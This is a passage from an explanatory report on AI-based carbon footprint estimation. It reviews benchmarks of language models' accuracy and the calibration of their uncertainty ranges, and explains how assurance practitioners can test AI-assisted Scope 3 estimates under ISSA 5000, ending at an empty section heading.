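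### Errors that cancel

Suppose a manufacturer has declared a footprint of 100 kg for a device, with a breakdown by component, and a model produces its own breakdown:

| Component | Declared (kg) | Model (kg) | Difference (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit board | 60 | 30 | −30 |
| Housing | 30 | 55 | +25 |
| Packaging | 10 | 12 | +2 |
| **Total** | **100** | **97** | **−3** |

The model's total is only 3% too low, which would pass almost any test of totals. But its estimate for the circuit board is half the declared figure and its estimate for the housing is nearly double, so it identifies the wrong part as the largest source. If the manufacturer could cut the emissions of either part by 40%, the model would predict a saving of 22 kg from the housing and 12 kg from the board. According to the declared figures, the housing would save 12 kg and the board 24 kg, so a manufacturer that relied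 on the model would choose the housing and get half the reduction it could have had.

The close match is also luck, and it may not last. If the next version of the device uses half as much housing material, the declared total falls to 85 kg and the model's to 69.5 kg, which is 18% too low. The model has made no new mistake, but its overestimate of the housing is now too small to offset its underestimate of the board.

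Ulissi and colleagues argue that different applications of AI footprinting need different levels of scrutiny. Someone who only wants a rough total for a large range of products can tolerate component errors that cancel out in the total, but a designer choosing which part to change needs accurate estimates for each component. Component errors are also harder to test for than errors in the total. Manufacturers' reports typically divide a footprint by life-cycle stage, such as manufacturing, transport and use, rather than by component, so a tester usually needs experts to supply component figures for comparison.

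### Better results for electronics

Zhang, Schulz and Iyer (2025) report much closer agreement in *Sustainability assessment using multimodal AI agents*. Their system has two agents, which are programs that use a language model to plan tasks and operate tools. The user gives the name of an electronic device, and one agent works out which kinds of component it should contain. The other agent searches for product specifications and photographs of the inside of the device. It finds these on repair sites such as iFixit and in the files of the Federal Communications Commission, which certifies devices with radio parts in the United States. The first agent then checks the parts list for gaps and sends the second to search again.

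Ordinary image software does much of the remaining work. It finds the circuit board, identifies the chips and measures them against a ruler or a component of known size in the photograph. In tests on products with published board dimensions, the average error was about 5%. The system then multiplies the parts list by emission factors from databases such as ecoinvent. The whole process takes less than a minute, and the estimate covers only emissions from production.

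For iPhones, the estimates differed from Apple's published footprints by 18% on average. For seven other categories of electronics that the researchers had not used during development, the differences were between 5% and 19%. With average differences this small, nearly all the products would probably pass the factor-of-two test in *PCFBench*.

The researchers also tried estimating footprints without the parts list. This method finds products with similar features, such as memory and screen size, and takes a weighted average of their declared footprints. Its average error was 12% on Asus products held back from training. It beat GPT-4o and three standard statistical models in five of six comparisons, so its accuracy probably isn't just due to the task being easy.

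In a third experiment, the researchers compared the AI system with nine people who had professional backgrounds in materials science or life cycle assessment, which adds up the environmental effects of making, using and disposing of a product. Each person received 90 database entries for plastics, with the emission factors hidden, and chose the closest match for each from other entries. They could use search engines and chatbots. Their choices had an average error of 144%, compared with 24% for the AI system.

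This comparison somewhat favours the AI method, because it could blend the factors of several similar materials while the experts had to choose one. MAPE also penalises large overestimates more than large underestimates, although the AI method stayed ahead when the researchers excluded outliers. The experiment shows most clearly how unreliable a sensible human choice can be. Experts often matched extruded polystyrene, at 10.5 kg per kilogram, to general-purpose polystyrene, at 3.75. The names are nearly the same, but the extruded version includes an additional manufacturing step.

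Several of the researchers have applied for a related patent, and two work for Google and Amazon. The team compared the device estimates with published footprints and released its code, so outsiders can check most of the results.

### Models working from memory

Earlier tests mostly measured what a language model knows without looking anything up. *AutoPCF* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compared five models on how well they could describe how products are made and list the inputs and outputs. It then estimated carbon footprints for three products with an automated system that cut modelling time from days to minutes. Three products are enough to show that the method can work at all, but too few to show how often it fails.

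*An Expert-grounded benchmark of General Purpose LLMs in LCA* (Donaldson, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) tested more broadly the knowledge that footprinting requires. Eleven models completed 22 tasks, such as answering factual questions, summarising text and citing sources, without search tools. Seventeen practitioners, who did not know which model had written which answer, submitted 168 reviews. They judged that 37% of the responses contained inaccurate or misleading information.

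The reviewers assessed short written answers, and a single flaw was enough to count against an otherwise good one, so the 37% figure is not the share of AI footprints that are wrong. In trials, some reviewers marked accurate answers as misleading because of the explanation or formatting. The paper's discussion puts the share of answers with factual errors at around one in five. Average scores for scientific accuracy ranged from 2.1 to 2.8 across the models, on a scale where 2 meant average and 3 meant good.

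Differences between the models are less certain. The rate of inaccurate or misleading answers ranged from 25% for three models to 62.5% for DeepSeek-R1, but each model received only about 15 reviews. DeepSeek-R1 was also at a disadvantage because the survey displayed its reasoning and final answer as one continuous text, which confused reviewers. Few answers had more than one reviewer, so the researchers could not measure how often the experts agreed.

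Some models invented citations at rates of up to 40%. (The paper's formula for this rate counts the correct citations, but that is probably a mistake, because the researchers treat a low rate as good.) Reviewers found no invented citations from the Claude, Mistral, Nova and OpenAI models. The researchers concluded only that the rate for these models was below about 10%, because they had too few citations to say more. The true rate may be higher, because a model that invents one citation in ten still has about a 35% chance of giving ten genuine ones in a row.

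All 11 models came out between November 2024 and April 2025. They include GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which several generations of models have since replaced. The results are best read as a baseline for what models of that period could do from memory, and current error rates are probably lower.

Age is a bigger problem for *Generative pre-trained transformer is not currently a substitute for expert knowledge* (2026), a study from the Norwegian research institute SINTEF. It appeared in July 2026 but tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model from 2023. The researchers also studied quantities of plastic rather than emissions. They fine-tuned the model (trained it further on examples of the task) and asked it to estimate which plastics imported products contain. They also asked for the amounts of eight polymers in packaging in use in Norway from 1951 to 2020.

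More training examples improved the first set of estimates, and more rounds of training improved the second. Neither set was comparable to the experts' estimates. This is good evidence that a 2023 model could not replace an expert in plastics accounting, even after extra training. It provides little evidence about whether a 2026 model could, and almost none about carbon footprints.

### Why the results differ

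The age of the models doesn't explain the pattern. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, a small 2024 model older than all 11 that Donaldson and colleagues tested, and still got estimates within about 19% of published footprints. Access to data probably mattered at least as much as the strength of the model, though the tasks are too different for a direct comparison.

Phones are unusually well documented. Regulators publish photographs of their insides, hobbyists take them apart, and their main chips have public specifications. No such record exists for a drum of industrial solvent or an unbranded bracket in a manufacturer's purchase ledger. Emissions from Norwegian packaging in the 1950s are even harder to estimate, because much of the relevant data may never have existed. A company therefore shouldn't expect the 19% error that a system achieved for electronics to hold for everything it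 buys.

The range of products also affects the score. If every phone in a test has a declared footprint between 50 and 80 kg, an answer of 63 kg for every phone would never be off by more than 26%. The same strategy would fail badly on products ranging from textiles to chemicals. A percentage error is therefore easier to interpret when the tester also reports how well a simple guess would have done.

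Retrieval can help with less documented products, at least when similar ones have published footprints. *Trading Engagement for Sustainability* describes a useful way to check this. It compared several estimation methods on products from the Carbon Catalogue, a public collection of product footprints, after holding those products back from the system. It then used the results to choose a method for Amazon products. The results may not apply to them, because products with published footprints may differ from those without.

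### When the answer key is an estimate

Zhang and colleagues state that the company-reported footprints they used are "not ground truth", because companies are not transparent about their assumptions and what they include. An error in the declared total can make a good estimate fail. If a manufacturer declares 45 kg for a product whose footprint is actually 100 kg under the same conventions, a model that answers 100 kg fails the factor-of-two test, while one that repeats the erroneous 45 kg gets full marks.

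When the errors in the declared totals are independent of the model's errors, they make the model look worse than it is. The typical disagreement d then depends on the model's typical error m and the answer key's typical error k:

d² = m² + k²

If the model and the answer key typically differ by 19%, and the key is typically off by 15%, the model is typically off by about 12%.

But the errors are often not independent, since the manufacturer and the AI system may take the same wrong emission factor from the same database. A system trained on declared totals can also learn the manufacturer's habits. The 12% error for Asus products measures how closely the method reproduces Asus's published numbers, which could themselves be 19% off. Zhang and colleagues describe their method as outperforming the uncertainty that technology companies report for their own assessments, which is roughly 19% or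 more. For Dell products, the average error was 17% after the researchers adjusted for differences between the two companies' footprints. Like an industry average, the method also cannot reflect one manufacturer's switch to renewable electricity, as the researchers acknowledge.

A system may also have already seen the published footprints used to score its estimates. The *Eco-Amazon* prompt requires the model to look for an official footprint first, which is sensible in ordinary use but would let it copy the answer in a test. Testers can block manufacturers' reports during a search, but they can't remove them from a model's training data. Donaldson and colleagues reduced this risk by writing new questions, which is harder to do with footprints because testers rely on the published ones to score the estimates.

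For some products, no single declared total is a reasonable target. Donaldson and colleagues cite estimates for bioenergy that range from −56 to 163 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent per megajoule, depending on where the analyst draws the boundary and what happens to the soil. Percentage errors are of little use here because the fuel adds emissions in some published estimates and removes them in others. A tester would have to set the assumptions, then score the model on whether it followed them.

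Comparisons that score both methods against the same answer key are more robust. In *PCFBench*, flaws in the declared totals affect the scores of both methods, so they are unlikely to explain why the pass rate fell from 77% for direct answers to 58% or less for step-by-step ones. If the models had memorised some of the totals, however, that would inflate the direct score and exaggerate the drop. Companies' internal supply-chain data would provide a better test, because a model is less likely to have seen it. Zhang and colleagues call a comparison with such data an important next step.

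## Can a model's own range of uncertainty be trusted?

A language model that estimates a footprint of 100 kg can also give a range, such as 80 to 120 kg, with 90% confidence that it contains the true value. Reliable ranges would solve much of the oversight problem, because a reviewer who could not check a figure would at least know how wrong it might be. But when researchers test models' ranges on questions with known answers, the ranges usually turn out to be much too narrow.

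### Scoring a range

The coverage of a set of ranges is the share that contain the true value. A model that gives 90% intervals should have a coverage of about 90%, and it is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. But a model could cover everything by answering "between zero and a billion tonnes" every time, so researchers also measure sharpness, which is how narrow the ranges are. The Winkler score combines the two:

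S = (U − L) + (2/α)·d

Here L and U are the lower and upper ends of the range, and d is the distance from the true value to the range, or zero if the value falls inside. α is the share of misses the stated confidence allows, so it is 0.1 for a 90% interval. Lower scores are better. If the true footprint is 110 kg, a range of 80 to 120 scores 40 and a range of 60 to 140 scores 80. If the true footprint is 130 kg, the narrow range scores 40 + 20 × 10 = 240, while the wide one still scores 80.

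Under this penalty, an honest range scores best on average. Raising the upper end by 1 kg adds one point but removes 20 if the truth lies further up, so it lowers the expected penalty as long as the chance of that is more than one in 20. The same applies at the lower end. The best range therefore leaves a 5% chance on each side, as a 90% interval should.

### Ninety-nine percent sure, 65% right

*LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test called FermiEval. Its questions come from the Science Olympiad, an American school competition, and ask for rough estimates of quantities, such as the number of pennies needed to cover Pennsylvania (about 10 trillion). Three small commercial models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, answered 500 test questions by giving a range for each, with a lower and an upper power of ten.

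The models' 99% intervals contained the answer 65% of the time on average, so they missed about 35 times in 100 instead of once. Asking for a higher confidence level made little difference. GPT-4o-mini's intervals contained the answer 63% of the time at a stated 90%, 59% at 95% and 64% at 99%. Some of the official answers are estimates too, such as the total weight of all the ants on Earth, but the answer key would have to be wrong very often to explain this many misses.

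The researchers suggest that a model represents the full spread of possible answers to some degree, but bases each range on only part of it, leaving out the unlikely values at either end. If that part holds a share β of the probability, an interval with a stated confidence of 1 − α has an actual coverage of β(1 − α). With β at 0.65, stated levels of 90%, 95% and 99% would give coverages of 59%, 62% and 64%, which is nearly as flat as the observed results. The researchers present this account as an assumption, and other explanations could produce the same pattern. But GPT-4o-mini's stated ranges do seem to have left out some of the information it had about its uncertainty. When the researchers built its 99% intervals from the probabilities it assigned to each possible answer, coverage rose from 64% to 90%.

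### An opinion worth five samples

In *OPENESTIMATE*, Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025) asked six models to estimate 178 statistics drawn from datasets on jobs, company finance and health, and to give each answer as a probability distribution rather than just a range. Many of the statistics described unusual groups, such as adults with diabetes and a certain level of mercury in their blood, so the models were unlikely to have seen the answers in training.

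The researchers compared these estimates with ones based on five random records from the same group, such as five patients or five job postings. Most models' average errors were at least as large as those of the five-record estimates. If this result held for supply chains, a model's estimate of the average emissions of a group of suppliers would be about as accurate as one based on verified figures from five of them. Adding estimates from one model, o4-mini, to a small sample gave a more accurate answer than the sample alone in 50% to 82% of cases, depending on the dataset and the sample size.

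The link between confidence and accuracy was weak. For health statistics, models tended to be more accurate when they were more confident, but this pattern was not reliable for jobs or finance. On this evidence, a reviewer with 10,000 product footprints could not safely skip a product just because its range is narrow.

### Newer models

In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) gave 400 similar questions to eleven models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The models' 95% intervals contained the true value only 9% to 44% of the time. Larger models did better, but letting a model reason for longer did not consistently help. In a small trial, access to web search raised the median error by 77% for Gemini 3 Pro and by 140% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

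*QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) reports better results for forecasts. The models answered 1,000 numerical questions about events between September 2025 and January 2026, and could search an archive of earlier news. The 90% intervals from the best of the 11 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, contained 79% of outcomes. Newer models generally did better than their predecessors, so models released since may do better still.

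Coverage fell as the quantities grew. Most models covered more than 80% of answers between 1 and 10, but less than 65% of those above 100,000, although the questions with large answers may also have been harder for other reasons. A large company's footprint in tonnes can easily exceed 100,000.

Both tests included Claude Opus 4.5. When it had background information, its 90% intervals covered 65% to 73% of Qin and Andriushchenko's outcomes, while its 95% intervals covered 43% of the statistics used by Hobor and colleagues. A model's coverage therefore depends heavily on the questions.

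A wide range isn't necessarily a cautious one. In *Algorithmic Blindness in Large Language Models* (2026), models predicted how well various algorithms would perform. Their ranges were 8 to 27 times wider than the true intervals, but were so misplaced that they contained the true value only 13% to 39% of the time.

People are also overconfident. In *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?*, experts gave 75% intervals for four outcomes. On average, their intervals contained 1.8 of the outcomes, whereas well-calibrated intervals would contain three. For laypeople, the average was 0.5. An expert's range may be better than a model's, but it also needs testing.

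### Training for calibration

Developers can train a model to state its confidence more accurately. Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026) did this with a small open model in *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*. They sampled several answers to each question and measured how much the answers differed. They then used questions with known answers to convert this spread into a probability of error, and trained the model to state that probability.

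The average gap between the model's stated and actual error rates fell from 42 percentage points to 7. On school maths problems, which the researchers had not used in training, it fell from 32 to 3. A more common method, which rewards the model for stating probabilities close to what actually happened, reduced the gap to 16 points on the kinds of question used in training but left it at 33 on the maths problems. A vendor's claim that its model is well calibrated therefore means little unless the vendor also says which questions it used to test the model.

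*Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) trained a separate program to read confidence from a model's internal activity. The improvements in calibration were highly inconsistent when the program was moved between factual recall, logic and mathematics.

Most of this work concerns answers that are either right or wrong. Footprint estimates need calibrated numerical ranges, which *Reinforcement Learning over Predictive Distributions for LLM Regression* (2026) addresses more directly. Its training method made the spread of a model's repeated predictions a better guide to the size of its errors. But a model learns this from questions with known answers, and a company has few of those for its supply chain.

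### Repairing ranges with past misses

Conformal prediction corrects a model's ranges without retraining it. Suppose a manufacturer has metered the production of 19 products, and has fixed a convention for dividing shared emissions, so it knows their footprints. It wants 90% intervals for its other products. In the version that Epstein and colleagues used, it would proceed as follows:

1. Ask the model for a 90% interval for each of the 19 products.
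2. Record how far each true footprint falls outside its interval. If it falls inside, record the distance to the nearer end as a negative number.
3. Sort these misses from smallest to largest and take number (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up, where n is the number of known answers. Here that is 0.9 × 20, so the manufacturer takes the 18th.
4. Widen every new interval by that amount at both ends. If the 18th miss is 12 kg, a range of 80 to 120 kg becomes 68 to 132 kg.

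If a new product is the same sort of case as the 19 known ones, its miss is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. In 18 of those places, it is no larger than the 18th known miss, so the widened interval contains the truth at least 90% of the time. This is true however the model works, although a terrible model's intervals become very wide.

The method worked well in both studies that tried it. On FermiEval, it brought 99% intervals close to 99% coverage and cut the average Winkler score from about 293 to 119. Hobor and colleagues also got close to their 95% target with a version that scales each range instead of adding a fixed amount. But by their formula, the corrected ranges were typically 4 to 10 times as wide as the originals. (They describe the expansion as two to five times, but the formula adds that multiple of the original width on each side of the estimate.)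 For an estimate of 100 kg, a range of 80 to 120 kg would become 20 to 180 kg at 4 times the width, and −100 to 300 kg at 10 times, which is too wide to be useful.

Higher confidence also requires more known answers, because with too few, the rule in step 3 would require a larger miss than any on record. A 95% interval needs at least 19 known answers, and a 99% interval needs at least 99. Hobor and colleagues recommend a minimum of 15, which is too few to guarantee 95%.

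Even when the guarantee holds, it applies only on average across all cases. If a company buys equal numbers of electronic and chemical products, the intervals could contain the true value for 99% of the electronics and only 81% of the chemicals and still reach 90% overall.

### The missing known answers

The guarantee requires the known and new cases to be exchangeable, meaning that the cases with answers don't differ systematically from those without. In carbon accounting they usually do differ, since suppliers that meter their machines are probably larger and better documented than those that don't. Suppose estimates miss by more than 12 kg for 10% of metered products but 40% of unmetered ones. The manufacturer's "90%" intervals would then cover only 60% of the unmetered products, and its 19 records would not reveal the problem. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration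 of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) states that such a shift nullifies the guarantee.

Investors face a similar problem with company emissions. *Estimation of Corporate Greenhouse Gas Emissions via Machine Learning* (2021) describes a model that produces probability distributions for the Scope 1 and 2 emissions of companies that don't disclose them. The reported figures available for checking such a model come from companies that do disclose, and whether a company discloses may depend on how much it emits.

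A company could use declared totals as its known answers, since it has more of them. The guarantee would then apply to the declared total. A 90% interval would have a 90% chance of containing the figure that the manufacturer would have published. If manufacturers routinely omit some process, the interval would not account for it either.

Researchers who rely on human experts have dealt with this problem for decades. In Cooke's Classical Model, a method for combining expert judgements, experts first answer "seed" questions whose answers the analyst knows but they don't. Their scores determine how much their answers to the real questions count. The seed questions should closely resemble the real ones, but this often makes them resemble each other. In *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, Calleo (2026) estimates that in three social-science studies,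 18 to 21 seed questions carried only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. Twenty test products whose footprints all depend on the same steel factor would likewise carry less information than twenty independent ones.

*A commentary on "how to interpret expert judgment assessments of twenty-first century sea-level rise"* cites a check of this method on 62 expert studies, in which researchers set the weights using some of the seed questions and tested them on the others. This can show that performance on some questions with known answers predicts performance on others, but not that it predicts performance on the unknown quantities the experts were asked to estimate.

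Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, use known answers mainly to rule estimators out. They disqualify a model if it is badly calibrated on similar questions with known answers, or if its estimates don't respond sensibly to new evidence. A model that passes may still be wrong about the quantity of interest. Good central estimates are also no reason to trust the ranges around them. In their tests, the models' central estimates closely tracked the true values, but their ranges contained the truth in only 39% to 80% of cases.

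A model's stated confidence can be somewhat informative even when nobody knows the answer yet. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra estimate its chances of resolving open mathematical conjectures, then asked it to attempt 87 of them. In 71% of pairs made up of one conjecture it resolved and one it didn't, it had given the resolved one the higher probability. But the researchers could score these predictions only because mathematicians can check a proof once they have it.

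None of these tests asked for a carbon footprint, but models were overconfident about trivia, health, company finance and future events, so they are probably overconfident about footprints too. The main exception is the jobs data used by Renda and colleagues, where the models' distributions were somewhat too wide. It is much harder to predict how large the error would be for footprints, because a single model's coverage varied by more than 20 percentage points between tests. A reviewer can reasonably assume that a model's range for a footprint is too narrow, but cannot correct it by multiplying its width by a standard factor.

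Coverage has no meaning for the part of a footprint that depends on convention until someone chooses the convention. A model that answers "100 to 500 tonnes, with 90% confidence" for the precision fittings described earlier has assigned a probability to the choice between dividing emissions by weight and by revenue. A separate range for each rule would be more useful, covering only the uncertainty that metering could in principle have resolved.

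## What can an auditor test when the true value is unknown?

An auditor who cannot find out how many tonnes a company's suppliers emitted can still check whether the company multiplied the right numbers, left out a subsidiary or picked a convenient emission factor. Auditors assess estimates largely through such tests, which can have definite answers even when the total cannot be verified. Some tests work just as well when a language model helped make the estimate, but others become much less useful.

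### What an assurance conclusion covers

The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *International Standard on Sustainability Assurance 5000* (2025) reproduces ISSA 5000, a standard written by the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), which sets standards for auditors around the world. ISSA 5000 applies to reporting periods that begin on or after 15 December 2026, so for a company whose financial year is the calendar year, it will first apply to the 2027 report. Practitioners may apply it earlier.

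Under ISSA 5000, a practitioner judges a figure against criteria, the rules the company used to measure and report it. For Scope 3 emissions, these are typically a published standard, such as the GHG Protocol's, and the company's own policies where that standard allows a choice. A clean conclusion on a total means the company prepared and disclosed it in line with the criteria, in all material respects, not that the total equals the true value. For the precision fittings described earlier, a practitioner could give a clean conclusion on either 100 tonnes (by weight) or 500 (by revenue) if the company applied its rule consistently and explained it.

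The conclusion is therefore only as informative as the criteria. ISSA 5000 presumes that criteria are suitable if they come from the law or from a recognised body with a transparent process, unless something suggests otherwise. A company's own criteria get no such presumption, and the practitioner has to consider whether they are relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. An instruction to ask a language model for the footprint would probably fail this test, because two people who followed it could get very different figures.

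An estimate can be misstated even when nobody knows the true value. Examples in ISSA 5000 include an unreasonable judgement by management, a change of method without good reason, and information that lacks sufficient evidence. A practitioner who finds that nothing supports a number can therefore object to it without proposing a better one.

### Limited and reasonable assurance

For reasonable assurance, the practitioner gathers enough evidence to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level, then gives a positive opinion that the company prepared the information properly. For limited assurance, the practitioner does less work, accepts more risk, and reports only whether anything came to their attention that suggests a material misstatement. They must also warn readers that the level of assurance is "substantially lower" than for reasonable assurance.

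The two levels have different requirements for estimates:

| | Limited assurance | Reasonable assurance |
|---|---|---|
| Where the practitioner looks for risks | The disclosure as a whole | Specific claims within it, such as accuracy or completeness |
| Company's use of the criteria | Evaluate | Evaluate |
| Method | Evaluate whether it is appropriate and consistent | Test how management selected and applied it* |
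| Assumptions and data | No specific requirement | Test whether they are appropriate* |
| Independent estimate | Optional | An alternative to testing management's process |
| Unexpected trends | Ask management, then consider doing more | Ask management and obtain evidence for the answer |

\* Required if the practitioner chooses to test management's process.

The missing requirement for assumptions and data matters a great deal for spend-based estimates, because a company may apply the method consistently while using the wrong factor for its largest purchase. In a limited assurance engagement, the practitioner might never examine that factor unless something else pointed to it as a risk. If the practitioner finds a sign of material misstatement, ISSA 5000 requires further work until the practitioner can either confirm the misstatement or conclude that it is unlikely.

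The IAASB's *International Standard on Sustainability Assurance (ISSA) 5000 Implementation Guide* (2025) illustrates the difference between limited and reasonable assurance with a company whose water use falls sharply while production stays constant. Management explains that it repaired leaks and installed low-flow fixtures. For limited assurance, the practitioner considers this explanation and may decide to look at the repair invoices. For reasonable assurance, the practitioner must get evidence that supports the explanation, and may also need to check the water bills.

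At both levels, the practitioner has to consider whether management's choices show bias, even if each is reasonable on its own. Suppose the manufacturer could defend a range of values for each of its four emission factors, and each time picked a value 10% below the middle of the range. Its total would be 4,410 tonnes instead of 4,900. No single factor would look wrong, but the pattern would be a reason to question all of them.

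### Three routes from financial auditing

Auditors of financial statements have long dealt with figures they cannot verify directly, such as the amount a bank expects to lose on its loans. Their standard for this work is *ISA 540*. An earlier version defined an accounting estimate as an approximation made "in the absence of a precise means of measurement". The IAASB later revised the standard. According to its *Basis for Conclusions*, regulators and auditors of financial institutions wanted the revision to focus on a new accounting rule that required banks to model expected credit losses.

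The IAASB's *ISA 540 Flowchart Three Testing Approaches* sets out three ways to test an estimate:

- Obtain evidence from events that occur before the date of the auditor's report.
- Test how management made the estimate, including its methods, significant assumptions and data.
- Develop an independent estimate, either a single figure or a range, and compare it with management's.

For reasonable assurance, ISSA 5000 requires the practitioner to use at least one of the same three routes, but they are less effective for Scope 3 emissions than for loans. Borrowers eventually repay or default, so an auditor can compare last year's estimated losses with what happened and learn whether the bank tends to be optimistic. Most supply-chain emissions have no later outcome to compare with the estimate, so a company could underestimate them by half for ten years without any event revealing the mistake.

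### Testing the 4,900 tonnes

Suppose the manufacturer used a language model to assign each ledger line to a sector and choose an emission factor for it. Ordinary software then multiplied and added the numbers to get 4,900 tonnes. The practitioner has set materiality at 5%, or 245 tonnes. The 5% is illustrative because the practitioner has to decide what size of error would matter to the report's users.

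**Later events** won't reveal the true total, but they may change an input. ISSA 5000 gives revised emission factors as an example. If the dataset's publisher cut the steel factor from 0.8 to 0.7 kg per dollar before the practitioner signed the report, using the new factor would lower the estimate for steel parts from 3,200 to 2,800 tonnes. The practitioner would then check whether the criteria require the company to use it. This test is the same whether a person or a model chose the old factor.

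**Testing management's process** is more productive, and several of the tests are as strong as they were before AI:

- *Recalculation.* The practitioner multiplies the spending by the factors again and checks the sum. This takes minutes in a spreadsheet.
- *Completeness.* The practitioner compares the 10 million dollars in the calculation with purchases in the audited accounts. If only 9.7 million went through the model, somebody has to find the other 300,000.
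- *Source of the factors.* The practitioner looks up each factor in the dataset that the company cites, and checks that its year, currency and treatment of margins match the spending data.
- *Factor selection.* The practitioner reads invoices to see whether the model put purchases in the right sectors.

Factor selection deserves the most attention because the model chose the factors. Nobody knows how many tonnes of emissions a box of brackets caused, but an invoice usually shows whether the box contained steel brackets or circuit boards. The practitioner can therefore test the model's choices by checking a sample of them against the invoices.

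Suppose the practitioner selects 200 dollars at random from the 10 million and reads the invoice behind each one. The model chose the wrong sector for four of them, or 2%. At that rate, about 200,000 dollars of the whole ledger would be in the wrong sectors. The worst mistake would be to confuse steel parts, at 0.8 kg per dollar, with software, at 0.1 kg. If every error were of this kind and in the same direction, the total would be off by 140 tonnes, which is below materiality.

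However, the sample may have contained unusually few errors by chance. With four errors in 200 invoices, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 4.5%, and the worst-case error would then be 315 tonnes. The practitioner should therefore read more invoices or check which sectors the model confused. If it confused only electronic components and steel parts, whose factors differ by 0.5, even a 4.5% error rate would change the total by no more than 225 tonnes.

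**An independent estimate** does not use the original model. ISSA 5000 allows the practitioner to use a different model, different assumptions or an outside expert. Suppose the practitioner learns that the steel parts cost about 2.50 dollars per kilogram, so the manufacturer bought about 1,600 tonnes. If published factors for comparable parts range from 1.8 to 2.4 kg of emissions per kilogram, the steel accounts for 2,880 to 3,840 tonnes of emissions. With the company's own figures for its other purchases added, the total is 4,580 to 5,540 tonnes, which includes the reported 4,900.

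The practitioner may include in this range only amounts that sufficient evidence supports. A language model's range for its own estimate would not qualify without further evidence, especially as such ranges are usually too narrow. Asking a second language model for a total would not help much either, since both models may have been trained on the same sources.

### Tests that lose their value

When a person chooses an emission factor, the practitioner can ask why. ISSA 5000 suggests finding out whether the company considered alternative assumptions and why it rejected them. An analyst might answer that the parts are forged rather than cast, which the practitioner can check with the supplier. A language model will also give a reason when asked, but it generates that reason as new text, which may not describe how it made the original choice. The reason may still be useful as a claim to check,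 but it is poor evidence that anyone considered the alternatives.

The practitioner therefore has to ask management, which remains responsible for the estimate. If an employee reviewed the model's choices for the largest purchases and recorded the reasons, the practitioner can examine that review. If nobody reviewed them, a written statement that management considers its assumptions appropriate adds little. Under ISSA 5000, such a statement is required but is not sufficient evidence on its own.

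AI also makes it harder to rely on a stable method. ISSA 5000 allows practitioners to rely heavily on automated controls because of "the inherent consistency of IT processing". Once a practitioner has shown that a program applies a rule correctly and that nobody can change it without approval, they can expect it to keep applying the rule correctly. If nothing relevant has changed, they need test the control only once every three engagements.

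A language model may give different answers to the same question, and its provider may update it without the company noticing. Suppose last year's run assigned a million dollars of control units to electronic components, and this year's run assigns the same purchases to steel parts. The manufacturer's estimate rises by 500 tonnes, or about 10%, although it bought the same things. ISSA 5000 tells practitioners to challenge changes that have no basis in new circumstances or information. One way to find such changes is to run a sample of last year's ledger lines through the current system and compare the answers. Agreement would show that the system is consistent, but both sets of answers could be wrong.

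The company can restore most of the lost stability by saving the model's choices in a table, having an employee approve them and using ordinary software to apply the table from then on. The practitioner can then test the table like any other list of factors, and the model only needs to classify new kinds of purchase. Recording the model version and its instructions would also help.

Repeated runs also make it easier to bias an estimate. A company could run the model ten times and report the lowest total. Each run might be defensible, and the practitioner would see only the reported one unless the company kept all ten. A human analyst would take much longer to recalculate a footprint ten times and would probably remember doing so.

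These tests require a record of the ledger, sectors and factors the model used. If the model produced the 4,900-tonne estimate directly from a paragraph about the company, the practitioner has no calculation to repeat or selections to sample. An independent estimate might still show that the figure is plausible. But the company would have no evidence of its own for the figure, and a practitioner who could not find enough evidence elsewhere would have to modify the conclusion or withdraw.

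### The case of ABC plc

In March 2026, ACCA and CA ANZ, two professional bodies for accountants, published a worked example in *Demystifying the assurance of estimates and forward-looking information*. It follows ABC plc, a fictional maker of household goods, which estimates its Scope 2 emissions, those from purchased electricity and heat. The example involves no AI, but ABC changed its method and filled gaps in its data, a problem that many companies with AI-made estimates will share.

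ABC reports two Scope 2 figures. The location-based figure, 1.25 million tonnes, uses the average emissions of the local grid. The market-based figure, 0.20 million tonnes, gives the company credit for buying renewable electricity. In 2024 ABC stopped using one kind of renewable electricity certificate, which raised its reported emissions by 15%. ABC also extrapolated some data to cover the reporting period.

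If the 15% refers to the market-based figure, which certificates affect, an accounting change raised ABC's total by about 26,000 tonnes. Renewable electricity is prominent in ABC's public claims, and readers could draw the wrong conclusion from the trend. The practitioner therefore treats the change as more than a presentation issue that makes the two years harder to compare, and checks whether ABC applied the GHG Protocol consistently and whether it needs to explain the change more fully.

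For limited assurance, the practitioner asks why ABC changed its method, compares its emission factors with known ranges and evaluates how it extrapolated the missing data. For reasonable assurance, the practitioner also reads the board minutes on the certificates, recalculates the estimate, compares key assumptions with outside sources and samples invoices or meter logs. The practitioner can recalculate the estimate because extrapolation normally follows a formula. If a language model had filled the gaps without a formula, the practitioner would have to build a separate estimate of the missing data.

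A practitioner can do a simple check of this kind with the published figures. ABC gets 80% of its electricity from renewable sources. If that share counted as zero and the rest had average emissions, the market-based figure would be 20% of 1.25 million tonnes, or 0.25 million. ABC reports 0.20 million. Its remaining sites may be on cleaner grids, so the difference doesn't prove an error, but the practitioner should ask ABC to explain it.

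The case also appears to contain a mistake. ACCA and CA ANZ write that ABC assumes electricity is non-renewable at sites outside its central systems, and that this raises the location-based figure. The assumption should not raise that figure, which uses the grid average regardless of what kind of electricity a site has contracted to buy. A practitioner who found this in a real company's calculation could identify it as a misapplication of the criteria without knowing the company's true emissions.

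ACCA and CA ANZ do not show how the practitioner reaches a conclusion on ABC's report, and they warn that experience with ISSA 5000 is still limited. Their example is a good guide to what a practitioner might test, but not to how much uncertainty would be too much.

### When the uncertainty exceeds materiality

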